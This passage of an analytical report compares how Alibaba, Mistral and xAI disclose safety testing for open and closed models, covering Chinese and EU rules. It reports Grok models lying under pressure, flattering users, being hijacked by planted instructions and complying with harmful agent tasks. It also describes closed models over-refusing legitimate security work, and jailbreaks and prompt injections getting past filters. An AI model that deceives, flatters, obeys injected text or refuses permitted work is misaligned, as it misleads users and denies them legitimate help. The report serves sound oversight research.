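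The only evidence so far that Alibaba favours closed models is from one launch. Qwen3-Max was also closed and got no such statement. Alibaba could just as easily have made the statement because of the timing as because the weights were closed, since by late 2026 the risk of AI-assisted hacking was in the news and Qwen had become more capable. AlternativeTo reports that Alibaba promoted Qwen4-Max with a 48-hour run in which the model discovered a new coolant molecule for computer chips. Advertising a model's ability to do chemistry will prompt questions about chemical weapons, whether or not the company releases the weights.

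### Company-wide rules for using Qwen

Alibaba's *Model Governance* sets out six principles, including privacy protection and "Safety and Reliability". It prohibits using Qwen for sexual content involving minors, surveillance and facial recognition without consent, the promotion of terrorism or self-harm, fraud, disinformation and human trafficking. It also bars people from using Qwen to infer emotions in workplaces and schools unless the law allows it, a restriction similar to one in the EU's AI Act. A qualified professional must review any output used for medical, legal and financial decisions.

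The list does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It covers hacking with a general rule against bypassing security safeguards and another against interfering with critical systems such as power grids and voting machines. Alibaba's published rules therefore omit most of the dangers it addressed in training Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba does not distinguish between open and closed models on the page. The rules apply to "Qwen products and service", and responsibility rests with the people and organisations who deploy the model, which could include a company running downloaded weights. To enforce the rules, Alibaba lists automated checks, human review and user reports, followed by warnings, removal of content, limits on accounts and loss of access. These methods work only on its hosted services, not on copies of Qwen that people run on their own machines.

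Legal action is the only option left on the list, and it would be weak for the many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, because that license does not prohibit any particular use.

### What Chinese law requires

Chinese law gives Alibaba a reason to put more safety work into its hosted products. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies brought into force on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to that public.

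A provider must keep its service from generating illegal content, which in China includes material that undermines the state or the socialist system. If such content appears, the provider must stop and remove it, retrain the model or take similar steps, and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law. Before opening a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. This requirement covers most public chatbots.

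A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, shows what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks under headings such as violations of socialist values, discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The provider also needs a list of some 10,000 blocked keywords. (A national standard succeeded this document in November 2025, so the current thresholds may differ.)

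These duties fall on whoever runs the service. If a start-up in Shanghai downloads Qwen and opens a public chatbot, the start-up becomes the provider and has to do the filtering and filing. Alibaba's own duties come mainly from Qwen's apps and API in China. Posting weights on Hugging Face does not seem to count as offering a service to the Chinese public. The position is less clear for ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing site in China, though offering a file for download is still very different from running a chatbot.

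The rules create work that only the hosted product needs, such as keyword lists, monitoring and handling complaints, but they don't necessarily draw effort away from the open models. The easiest way to pass a refusal test is to train the model to refuse, and that training stays in the weights if the company later releases them. Under the 2024 document, providers that built on someone else's model were also supposed to use only registered ones. Alibaba wants Chinese businesses to build on Qwen, so it had a commercial reason to make the open versions pass as well.

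Some evidence suggests that downloadable Qwen models censor political topics. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that the company Interpretic AI found censorship in the open Qwen3.8-27B when it asked political questions in Chinese. The censorship occurs even when the model runs on a user's own computer, where Alibaba's filters can't reach it, so it must come from the weights. Alibaba may have trained it in deliberately, or the model may have picked it up from censored Chinese text. Interpretic AI has an interest in the result because it publishes a version of the model with the censorship removed, and nobody seemed to have replicated the measurement by 1 November.

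The Interim Measures also exclude services for people outside mainland China, whether the model's weights are open or closed. Foreign customers use closed Qwen models through Alibaba's international service, and the sample code in the Qwen3-Max post connects to an international address. Alibaba may well run the same filters everywhere for convenience, but these rules don't require it to.

These rules also don't explain the Qwen4-Max statement very well. The 31 risks are mostly about political content, discrimination and the rights of individuals and businesses, and the required tests don't measure whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. Alibaba had also been subject to the Interim Measures for two years when it launched Qwen3-Max without mentioning safety.

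China's regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test results. To offer Qwen3-Max to the Chinese public, Alibaba would have had to measure refusals on at least some version of the service, so the lack of a published refusal rate is very poor evidence that it never measured one. The lack of a published rate is stronger evidence for an open model that Alibaba does not also run as a public service, because the law gives the company no comparable duty to test the weights before it posts them.

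## What Mistral publishes about the safety of its open and closed models

Mistral has published more about the safety of Large 4, its open flagship, than about any of its closed models. When it released Large 4, it gave a refusal rate, named the test sets used to measure it and acknowledged that the model might help with real attacks. It does not appear to have published safety results for the closed Medium 3, or for the open Large 3 and Medium 3.5. In 2026 Alibaba, by contrast, made its fullest safety statement about a closed model, Qwen4-Max, though for both companies the evidence comes mostly from one launch.

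The legal class in the table is the one Mistral gives the model under the EU's AI Act.

| Model | Weights | Licence | Legal class | Published safety results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3 (May 2025) | Closed | None | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Large 3 (December 2025) | Open | Apache 2.0 | General-purpose AI model | None known |
| Medium 3.5 (2026) | Open | Modified MIT | Unconfirmed | None known |
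| Large 4 (October 2026) | Open | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Unconfirmed | Refusals of malicious cyber requests |

### Medium 3, Large 3 and Medium 3.5

There seems to be no public refusal rate, dangerous-capability test or account of safety training for Medium 3, the closed model where any extra care over closed models should show. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a clause in Mistral's terms of service that limits when the company may train on customers' data. One exception is material flagged by its automated moderation, which Mistral may use to improve its products and enforce its usage policy. Attempts to misuse the hosted service could therefore become training examples for the next open model. It is unclear how much Mistral uses this permission. Stanford CRFM asked for the main sources of user data in training and gave Mistral no credit on that item.

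The documents for the open Large 3 contain similarly little safety information. In its model card, Mistral describes the model's size and the 3,000 processors used to train it, and recommends it for assistants, scientific work and complex business tasks. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also offers Large 3, wrote its own card, which lists the training and testing data as "Undisclosed" and refers readers to Mistral's card for benchmark results. NVIDIA also tells developers that they need to test their systems before deployment. Neither card reports how often Large 3 refuses dangerous requests, so users who want to know would have to measure it themselves.

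Mistral also released Large 3 as a base model on the same day as the version tuned to follow instructions. People who wanted a model without any safety training Mistral gave the tuned version could start from the base model.

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, describes the Medium 3.5 card as made up of specifications, prices and licence terms. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* adds that Mistral leaves safety controls to whoever deploys the model and sets no minimum standard for them. The site's analysis is machine-generated, so this is weak evidence about what Mistral wrote, but it would be consistent with the card for Large 3. Until Large 4, whether a model was open or closed made little visible difference to what Mistral published about safety.

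### How Mistral released Large 4

When Mistral opened the API preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, it promised the weights by the end of the month but did not announce the licence terms. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted that Mistral's documentation listed both the weights and the licence as "Coming soon".

Mistral gave a less restricted version to the cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities that tested the model before its open release. It reduced the moderation and promised them "expanded cyber capabilities", but did not explain the phrase. Since Mistral called this version the same model, the phrase may refer to extra tools or different instructions rather than more training.

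Reducing the moderation was the right choice because Mistral was about to release the model for anyone to download. It put the testers in much the same position as an attacker with a downloaded copy, whereas tests of a fully filtered service partly measure the filter. A company that planned to keep the model closed would have less need for such a test.

Mistral has not published what the testers found about misuse. The comments it has passed on are about how useful the model is, and they would not help someone decide whether the weights were safe to release. Stanciuc reports that early testers, whom Mistral describes only as governments and enterprises, asked for more control over how long the model reasons. The consultancy Booz Allen praised the model's cost and how well it detects vulnerabilities.

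Mistral published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, the company said when it released them that it had observed since the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and that it would tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*, adds that attempts to attack live targets were refused while Mistral was monitoring requests.

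That reassurance applies mainly to the hosted preview, where Mistral could monitor requests. It is unclear whether the refusals came from the model or from the moderation around it. Mistral cannot monitor requests to downloaded copies, and an attacker who has one has no reason to install a later version with tighter safeguards.

Mistral could have kept the model on its own servers until the new safeguards were ready. But it had announced the deadline before testing was finished, and it does not appear to have named any result that would have made it wait. Some outside testing was still to come when Mistral published the weights. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reported that the security company Orange Cyberdefense intended to test the model in depth, and judged that opening the weights had revealed little about its strengths and faults. Orange's findings may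 help customers but come too late to affect the release. Cornelißen wrote that a detailed technical report was also still to come.

### The refusal figures

Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, compared with about 95% for the preview. It says this is the highest rate it has measured among open models. Its chart shows 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's Gemma 4 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

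Mistral's choice of rivals may favor its own model. On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and fix security flaws, Large 4 scores 51%, behind two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%). Mistral included both in its chart of cyber skill but not in its chart of refusals, so readers can't tell whether the most skilled open models are also the most likely to help attackers.

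Mistral took its prompts from three public test sets from 2024. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including malware and hacking. StrongREJECT has 313 requests that a model should refuse, on subjects from violence to fraud. AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks in eleven categories, including cybercrime, and each task requires a model to do something harmful in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Mistral used only the cyber-related prompts and does not seem to have said how many there were, though JailbreakBench would supply about ten.

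With so few prompts, a difference of 1.6 percentage points between the preview and the final model means little. Suppose Mistral had used 100 prompts and each version had answered a separate random sample. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, would be:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.966 × 0.034 / 100) ≈ 0.028

Chance would typically shift the result by 2.8 points, which is more than the improvement Mistral reports. Distinguishing the two rates at the usual 5% significance level would take about 1,200 prompts per version. Using the same prompts for both versions lowers that number, but probably not to the size of the sets Mistral used.

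Even a large, certain improvement would not show the effect of opening the model, because of the extra training in between. Measuring that effect would require comparing the hosted service with the final weights run on their own. Mistral attributes the 96.6% to "built-in guardrails", which suggests that it tested the model without its hosted filters, but it gives no figure for the hosted service that customers use.

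The rate is also a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If every rewording of a refused request had an independent 3.4% chance of success, 20 attempts would give an even chance of at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail on particular kinds of request, but that can help an attacker who finds the right kind. Mistral might notice the first few attempts on a hosted service and close the account, but nobody monitors a downloaded copy.

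Retraining would be even more effective, and Mistral does not appear to have published any test of how Large 4 behaves after being fine-tuned to stop refusing. For an open model, this is probably the most serious gap in the figures. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss before releasing it. Mistral's refusal figures also cover only cybersecurity, leaving out risks such as biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and self-harm.

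Mistral says Large 4 does security tasks "without unnecessary refusals", but it doesn't publish how often the model refuses legitimate work. The capability scores support this claim indirectly. Stanciuc reports a score of 79% on CyberGym-E2E, which has the model find, reproduce and patch real memory bugs in open-source software, and a model that refused such tasks would score close to zero.

It is less clear that the extra training improved these skills, as Stanciuc's article suggests it did. In its October announcement, Mistral reported 82% on what appears to be the same test. A fall from 82% to 79% could mean that the model had become slightly more cautious, or it could mean nothing, especially since LeMagIT mentions that Artificial Analysis has revised its tests.

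### Defenders, attackers and the same weights

Mistral's main argument for releasing a model with these skills is that defenders need one that will do security work. Before a company fixes a flaw, someone often has to prove it is real, usually with code that triggers it. An attacker would write much the same code. Developers of closed models can't see who is asking or why, so their models tend to refuse such requests. Mistral says these refusals are why Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on the test of reproducing and patching flaws. It also warns that a security team could lose access to a hosted model during an incident. With the weights on its own machines, the team can work under its own policies.

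In at least one real case, refusals by Anthropic's models delayed the victim of an attack. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July 2026. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. They then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which solved the problem.

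The case is a weaker argument for giving such models to everyone. Hugging Face is a well-known company, so a closed developer could easily have verified its identity in advance and lifted the restrictions. Mistral is preparing such a service itself. Antipov reports that it will offer vetted corporate partners a separate version of Large 4 for penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses), vulnerability analysis and simulated attacks. Partners may use it only on their own systems or on those whose owners have explicitly agreed.

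Mistral therefore protects the public weights with refusal training, and the version that refuses less with vetting and contracts. But someone with enough computing power could retrain the public weights into something close to the restricted version without being vetted. The separate version makes sense as a product for companies that would rather not do the retraining, though restricting access to it does little to stop attackers once the weights are public.

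The obvious objection to the release is that attackers can use the model too. Deccan Chronicle's *Mistral AI Publicly Releases Large 4, Targets Cybersecurity Users* (2026) notes that anyone can download the model and run it independently. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Fortune that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant this as a promise to banks and manufacturers that worry about losing their supplier, but it also means that Mistral couldn't cut off a ransomware gang.

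Mistral's best reply is probably that attackers gain little from Large 4 in particular, because they could already download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which both score higher on the cyber index. Mistral also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro complied with about half of the malicious requests.

Defenders can use the Chinese models too, as Hugging Face did, so that reply also seems to weaken the argument about defenders, but many of them won't use those models. Stock told Fortune that Chinese models might become subject to export controls or contain hidden behaviour that leaks a company's secrets. He is selling the alternative, so his warning deserves some suspicion, but a European bank or ministry may well have rules against Chinese software, whatever the real risk. Criminals aren't bound by such rules. If defenders are more selective than attackers about a model's origin, a European model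 of roughly equal skill helps defenders more.

This argument holds only while Large 4 is no better at attacks than the open models already available. Mistral says its gains from further training show "no signs of saturation". If a later version became much better at attacks than rival open models, Mistral could no longer cite them to argue that its own release added little danger. Developers also can't all rely on this argument indefinitely, because each new open model can be used to justify the next.

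### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on whoever puts a model on the European market, whether by selling access or by posting the weights, so leaving the hosting to others does not exempt Mistral. China's rules, by contrast, apply mainly to whoever runs a public service.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by that date, including Medium 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

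A developer's obligations depend largely on how much computing went into training the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives two thresholds, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Regulators treat a model trained with more than 10²³ operations as general-purpose. Its provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

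The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which roughly means that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can ask the Commission to accept that its model is an exception.

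A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, because a free licence does not reduce that risk.

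Large 3 qualifies for the exemption if it stays below the higher threshold, because its Apache 2.0 licence allows any use. Large 4 probably doesn't qualify at any size. Cornelißen explains that its licence, adapted from the permissive MIT licence, lets most people use, modify, retrain and share the model, even commercially. But any company that sells access to models must get a separate licence from Mistral before using Large 4 commercially. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences with such conditions. Whether Medium 3.5 qualifies depends on how Mistral modified its MIT licence.

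The hosting condition could help with safety, because it gives Mistral a say over which companies sell access to Large 4. Mistral could require them to run a guard model, such as its own Shieldstral, or to report abuse. There is no sign that it does, and the condition looks designed to keep rivals from undercutting Mistral's own API.

Below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act requires more documentation for a closed model than for a comparable open one. Regulators can request the technical documentation, but the public is entitled only to the training summary for either kind of model. Mistral may have detailed test results for Medium 3 that outside researchers will never see.

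### The Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains what these duties mean in practice. Signing it is voluntary, though ALLAI calls it the default way to demonstrate compliance. Mistral has signed, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which the European Commission (2025) describes as state-of-the-art practices for the most advanced models, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

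Under that chapter, a company must write a safety framework that sets out which risks it will look for, how much risk it will accept and what it will do when a model approaches that level. It must then assess each model before release and keep monitoring it afterwards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code names four risks that every assessment must cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Of these, Mistral's refusal figures for Large 4 concern only cyberattacks.

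The Code also calls for safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to break them, such as fine-tuning, and lets companies consider how they distribute the model. For a closed model, control over who can fine-tune it may be enough. A company that releases weights gives up that control, so it needs safeguards that survive retraining or evidence that the model isn't dangerous without them. Mistral has published neither for Large 4. If the chapter applies to the model, the Commission's AI Office should have received an assessment that addresses this.

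### Whether Large 4 counts as a systemic risk

Mistral keeps a public register of its models, with release dates, legal classes and downloadable documentation. In it, Mistral classes both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk. It is not clear how Mistral classes Large 4, Medium 3 or Medium 3.5, although ConductAtlas' *EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Classification* infers from context that Medium 3.5 is an ordinary general-purpose model.

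A rough calculation suggests that Large 4 is close to the threshold. A common rule of thumb puts the computing used in the main training run at six operations per active parameter per token. Mistral has given the active parameters (41 billion for Large 3 and 49 billion for Large 4) but apparently not the number of tokens. If both models had trained on 36 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba gave for Qwen3-Max, the results would be:

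Large 3: 6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.89 × 10²⁵

Large 4: 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁵

Large 3 would fall just below the threshold, which matches its class in the register, and Large 4 would fall just above it. Mistral also used a lot of reinforcement learning on Large 4, which adds more computing. But the estimate uses another company's token count, and with fewer than 34 trillion tokens, the main training run for Large 4 would have stayed under the threshold.

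Mistral could easily have trained Large 4 past the threshold of 10²⁵ operations with the hardware it used. Its 3,800 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell processors would reach that total in about a month at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The 3,000 older processors used for Large 3 would have needed more than three months. Mistral has not said how long either run took, so these figures don't establish whether Large 4 passed the threshold.

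If Large 4 is above the threshold, Mistral is required to have a safety framework and to have shown it to the AI Office. It does not appear to have published one. This does not necessarily indicate neglect, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and assessments only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. If the model is below the threshold, Mistral did not have to write a framework. In either case, the public cannot know what test result, if any, would have stopped Mistral from releasing the weights.

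## What xAI publishes about current Grok models and about the old ones it releases

xAI publishes refusal rates, honesty scores and tests of dangerous knowledge for its closed Grok models, but next to nothing about the safety of the two models it has opened. In August 2025 it issued a safety report on the closed Grok 4 and also released the weights of Grok 2, with a page of instructions for running it. Neither Alibaba nor Mistral has so clear a gap in favour of its closed models. Age may explain part of the gap, because the models xAI has opened were old and the ones it documents are new.

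### What came with the released weights

Grok-1 is a base model with no safety training, so it continues whatever text a user gives it, harmful or not. xAI calls it a "base model" in the announcement, which serves as a warning to readers who know the term. xAI does not appear to have published any safety test with the weights.

On Grok 2's Hugging Face page, xAI gives no safety results, intended uses or known faults. It mentions training only to say that Grok 2 is a post-trained model, so that people will use the right chat format. Hugging Face automatically warns there that the card's metadata are empty or missing. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how much developers disclose, lists Grok 2 with no information about training data, no datasheet and no paper.

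The licence requires commercial users to follow xAI's guidelines, which is the closest the company comes to stating what the released model is for. But readers can't learn from it how often the model will help with a crime.

xAI had something to say on that subject. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, the company wrote that previous generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and that planted instructions could hijack them. It did not name the generations, but Grok 2 is one of only a few candidates. xAI therefore described the faults of its older models in a document about the new one, and left them off the page where people were downloading an old one that same month.

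Grok 2 may also carry a privacy risk. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) disclosed that it had trained every Grok model except Grok-1 partly on data from users, and that the training data might incidentally include personal information. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data, and xAI does not seem to have published any test of whether Grok 2 repeats what users typed.

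### Grok 4's late safety report

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to *Grok 4*, Microsoft's Azure catalogue page for the model. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had published no system card and had not answered questions about whether one existed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless".

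Even so, Nolan cites a post on X in which Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had run dangerous-capability tests on Grok 4. Hendrycks gave no results.

The card of 20 August came six weeks after the launch. It is marked "Last updated", so xAI may have posted an earlier version, but no earlier than 17 July if Nolan's account is right. xAI reported results for the versions "now available to our customers", and it had changed Grok's instructions since the launch, after the model began looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the July version of Grok 4 would have scored.

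xAI has been quicker since then. It dated the Grok 4.6 card 12 August 2026, the day of the launch, and revised it five days later to correct results on four tests. The record for Grok 4.5, which according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) came out on 8 July, is less certain. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that it had no model card at launch, but the article appears to be AI-written and the company has since published a card.

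SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced the successor to Grok 4.6 as the company's flagship on 21 September, with a new, larger base model and what the company called its "best-calibrated safeguards to date". The most detailed recent figures are still those for Grok 4.6.

### What the cards measure

The table gives the main results for four closed models. Lower is better in the first six rows. The last two measure knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, so a high score means the model needs stronger safeguards.

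| Test | Grok 4 (2025) | Grok 4.1 Thinking (2025) | Grok 4.20 (2026) | Grok 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 7% | 0% | 0.93% |
| The same, with a jailbreak | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Harmful agent tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | 14% | 14% | 30% | Not reported |
| Hijacking attempts that worked (AgentDojo) | 2% | 5% | 33% | Not reported |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 49% | 27% | 1.9%, regraded |
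| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 4% | 0.04%, new test |
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 60% | 61% | 54% | 67% |
| Hazardous biology questions (WMDP-Bio) | 87% | 87% | 91% | 90% |

xAI changed several of the tests along the way, so the rows do not show smooth trends.

#### Refusals

For the refusal test, xAI wrote thousands of requests with clear criminal intent, and another model judged whether Grok had helped. According to the Grok 4 card, the requests covered six languages. Three months later, xAI admitted in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that, because of an error, its earlier cards had reported results only for the English prompts. In the first truly multilingual run, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. Grok 4 may therefore have had weaknesses in Arabic or Chinese that its perfect score didn't reflect. xAI deserves some credit for disclosing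 the mistake, which no outsider could have found.

The results are worse for agents, which take actions with tools instead of just answering. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, about twice the rate for Grok 4. AgentDojo tests whether a model can be hijacked, for instance by a hidden instruction to send out private data, placed in something it reads while working. These attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% against Grok 4.20. xAI still wrote that its safety training could "greatly improve the adversarial robustness" of the system, a phrase it had also used for Grok 4.1.

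SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes neither test, although the company sells that model mainly for agent work. SpaceXAI instead reports results from its own HackerBench, on which Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use hacking requests and refused none of the legitimate ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7%. SpaceXAI wrote the test and decided which requests a model should refuse, so a rival with a different policy was likely to do worse. HackerBench also can't replace AgentDojo, because a model that refuses hacking requests may still follow malicious instructions on a web page.

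SpaceXAI says Grok 4.6 generally refuses more reliably than Grok 4.5, and most of its figures support this. The exceptions are StrongREJECT, where the share of harmful requests answered rose from 1.5% to 3.9%, and self-harm conversations, where the failure rate rose from 0.50% to 0.84%.

#### Deception and sycophancy

MASK measures how often a model lies. The tester asks the model a question in a situation that rewards a false answer, then asks separately what it believes, and counts a lie if the two answers conflict. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions and Grok 4.1 on up to 49%. xAI still wrote that honesty training had reduced how often Grok 4.1 lied. That could be true if xAI was comparing it with a version of Grok 4.1 that lacked the training, but xAI gave no figure for such a version.

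The fall to 1.9% in Grok 4.6 is at least partly due to a change in scoring. SpaceXAI now excludes answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. That may well be a fairer way to count lies, since role-play isn't deception, but without a score under the old rules, nobody can tell how much of the fall, if any, came from better behaviour.

Sycophancy here means dropping a correct answer to agree with a user who suggests a wrong one. The rate rose from 7% in Grok 4 to 19% in Grok 4.1, or 23% when the model answered without reasoning. xAI brought it down to 4% in Grok 4.20, then switched to an internal test. In a second test, xAI gave Grok 4.20 pairs of conversations with users of opposite beliefs. The answers differed substantially in 35% of the pairs, almost the same share as for Grok 4.

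#### Dangerous knowledge

VCT measures how well a model or person can troubleshoot virology experiments. Human experts score 22%, and all four models in the table score more than twice that. xAI called Grok 4's biology capabilities the area of highest concern, so it added filters for biological and chemical weapons. For hacking, it relied on the model's refusals because outside testers had found Grok 4 worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete attack.

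xAI removed its safeguards before running these knowledge tests, because a refusal would hide what the model knows. It ran most of the refusal tests with at least some safeguards in place. The cards therefore give a fair idea of how much dangerous knowledge the bare weights contain, but a poor one of how readily the bare weights would share it. Someone deciding whether to open a model needs both.

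### Safeguards that sit outside the weights

Grok 4's refusals depended heavily on its system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. xAI found that adding its refusal policy to this prompt made the model refuse far more harmful requests, and that adding a warning about jailbreaks blocked many jailbreak attempts. xAI also relied mainly on instructions to be honest to limit deception. It published no scores for Grok 4 without these instructions, which is how the model would run if xAI released the weights and a user left the system prompt empty.

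A conscientious user could restore some of the missing safeguards, because xAI publishes the system prompts of its consumer products on GitHub, but an attacker would leave the prompts out. For the API version of Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, xAI adds a fixed reminder of its safety policy to the start of every system prompt and also runs input filters, according to its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025).

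The Grok 4.1 card is the only one with separate error rates for the filter. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology and none of those for restricted chemistry. When testers added a prompt injection to get past it, it missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry requests.

A rough calculation shows how much such a filter can matter. Suppose Grok 4.1 on its own would answer 7% of restricted biology requests, the same share as in the general refusal test, and that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Then the hosted service answers:

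0.07 × 0.03 = 0.0021, or about 0.2%

Without the filter, the rate is 7%, about 33 times higher. The filter helps less against a determined attacker, who gets 20% of requests through it, so it cuts the rate only fivefold. xAI has not published the true rate for the model alone, which could be well above or below 7%.

By Grok 4.20, xAI had shifted more of its safety work into training the model. It trained Grok on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests. It also lowered the reward for behaviour such as deception. If xAI releases Grok 4.20's weights, people who download them would get a model with this safety training, though they could remove it with further training.

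The Grok 4.20 card describes a test in which xAI used an automated auditor to put the model in situations that invited misuse, some of them with a system prompt that encouraged it. Under those prompts, Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to the newer model following system prompts better. Paying customers want that improvement, but it could make Grok 4.20 easier to misuse than Grok 4 if xAI released the weights of both, because anyone who runs downloaded weights writes the system prompt.

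Protection also varies among the closed services. SpaceXAI applies extra filters to Grok 4.6 only "on some deployment surfaces" and doesn't list them. Customers can reach the model through the company's API, Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office, and resellers such as OpenRouter and Databricks. Microsoft, which offered Grok 4 through Azure, found it less aligned than the other models it had evaluated for the same service, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Those results are hard to reconcile with the near-zero rates in xAI's card, unless Microsoft used harder prompts or tested Grok without xAI's instructions.

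### xAI's risk framework

xAI's framework sets out which dangers the company looks for and what it will do about them. It published one version in August 2025, another at the end of that December to comply with a new Californian law, and the latest on 30 June 2026.

The December version covers two dangers, malicious use and loss of control. xAI listed the steps that would be hard for someone trying to build a biological or chemical weapon, including getting round export controls, acquiring restricted pathogens and growing viruses in animal cells. To slow such a person down, it uses filters to detect conversations about those steps. Vetted users, such as safety auditors, can get answers that the public can't.

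That version also has two numerical limits. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and lied on fewer than half of the MASK questions. xAI built the biology and chemistry test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

The second limit is very loose, yet xAI soon exceeded it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a week after publishing the August framework, which had the same MASK limit, xAI released a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) called the overall risk low, partly because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. It also argued that people would use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. But it is strange to exempt an agent that writes and runs code from a test meant to catch loss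 of control.

Grok 4.1 then passed by a single point. MASK has 1,000 questions, so the standard error on a rate of 49% is:

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1000) ≈ 0.016

The one-point margin is smaller than this 1.6-point error, so a second run on similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit.

xAI (2026) dropped the numbers in the June version. It now looks for four dangers, which it takes from the EU's Code of Practice, and promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after considering "risk tiers" and safety margins. It doesn't publish the tiers. Six weeks later, SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. With a VCT score three times that of human experts, readers might want to know where the threshold is, but they can't find out from the framework.

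#### Whether the framework covers released weights

xAI mentions open weights in neither the December nor the June version. The June text covers the "development, deployment, and release" of its frontier models and makes evaluation a condition of releasing them for public use. Read literally, that would include posting weights. But a model that xAI has already replaced may no longer count as a frontier model, and the company names no test that it would run before opening one. It doesn't commit to checking how a model behaves without filters, or after a stranger has fine-tuned it.

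Most of xAI's listed emergency measures, such as cutting off accounts or temporarily shutting the system down, would also fail for a downloaded model. The December version said that the benefits of some types of release might outweigh the risks a benchmark identifies. xAI's example was giving a model with hacking skills to trusted defenders, which is nearly the opposite of letting anyone download it.

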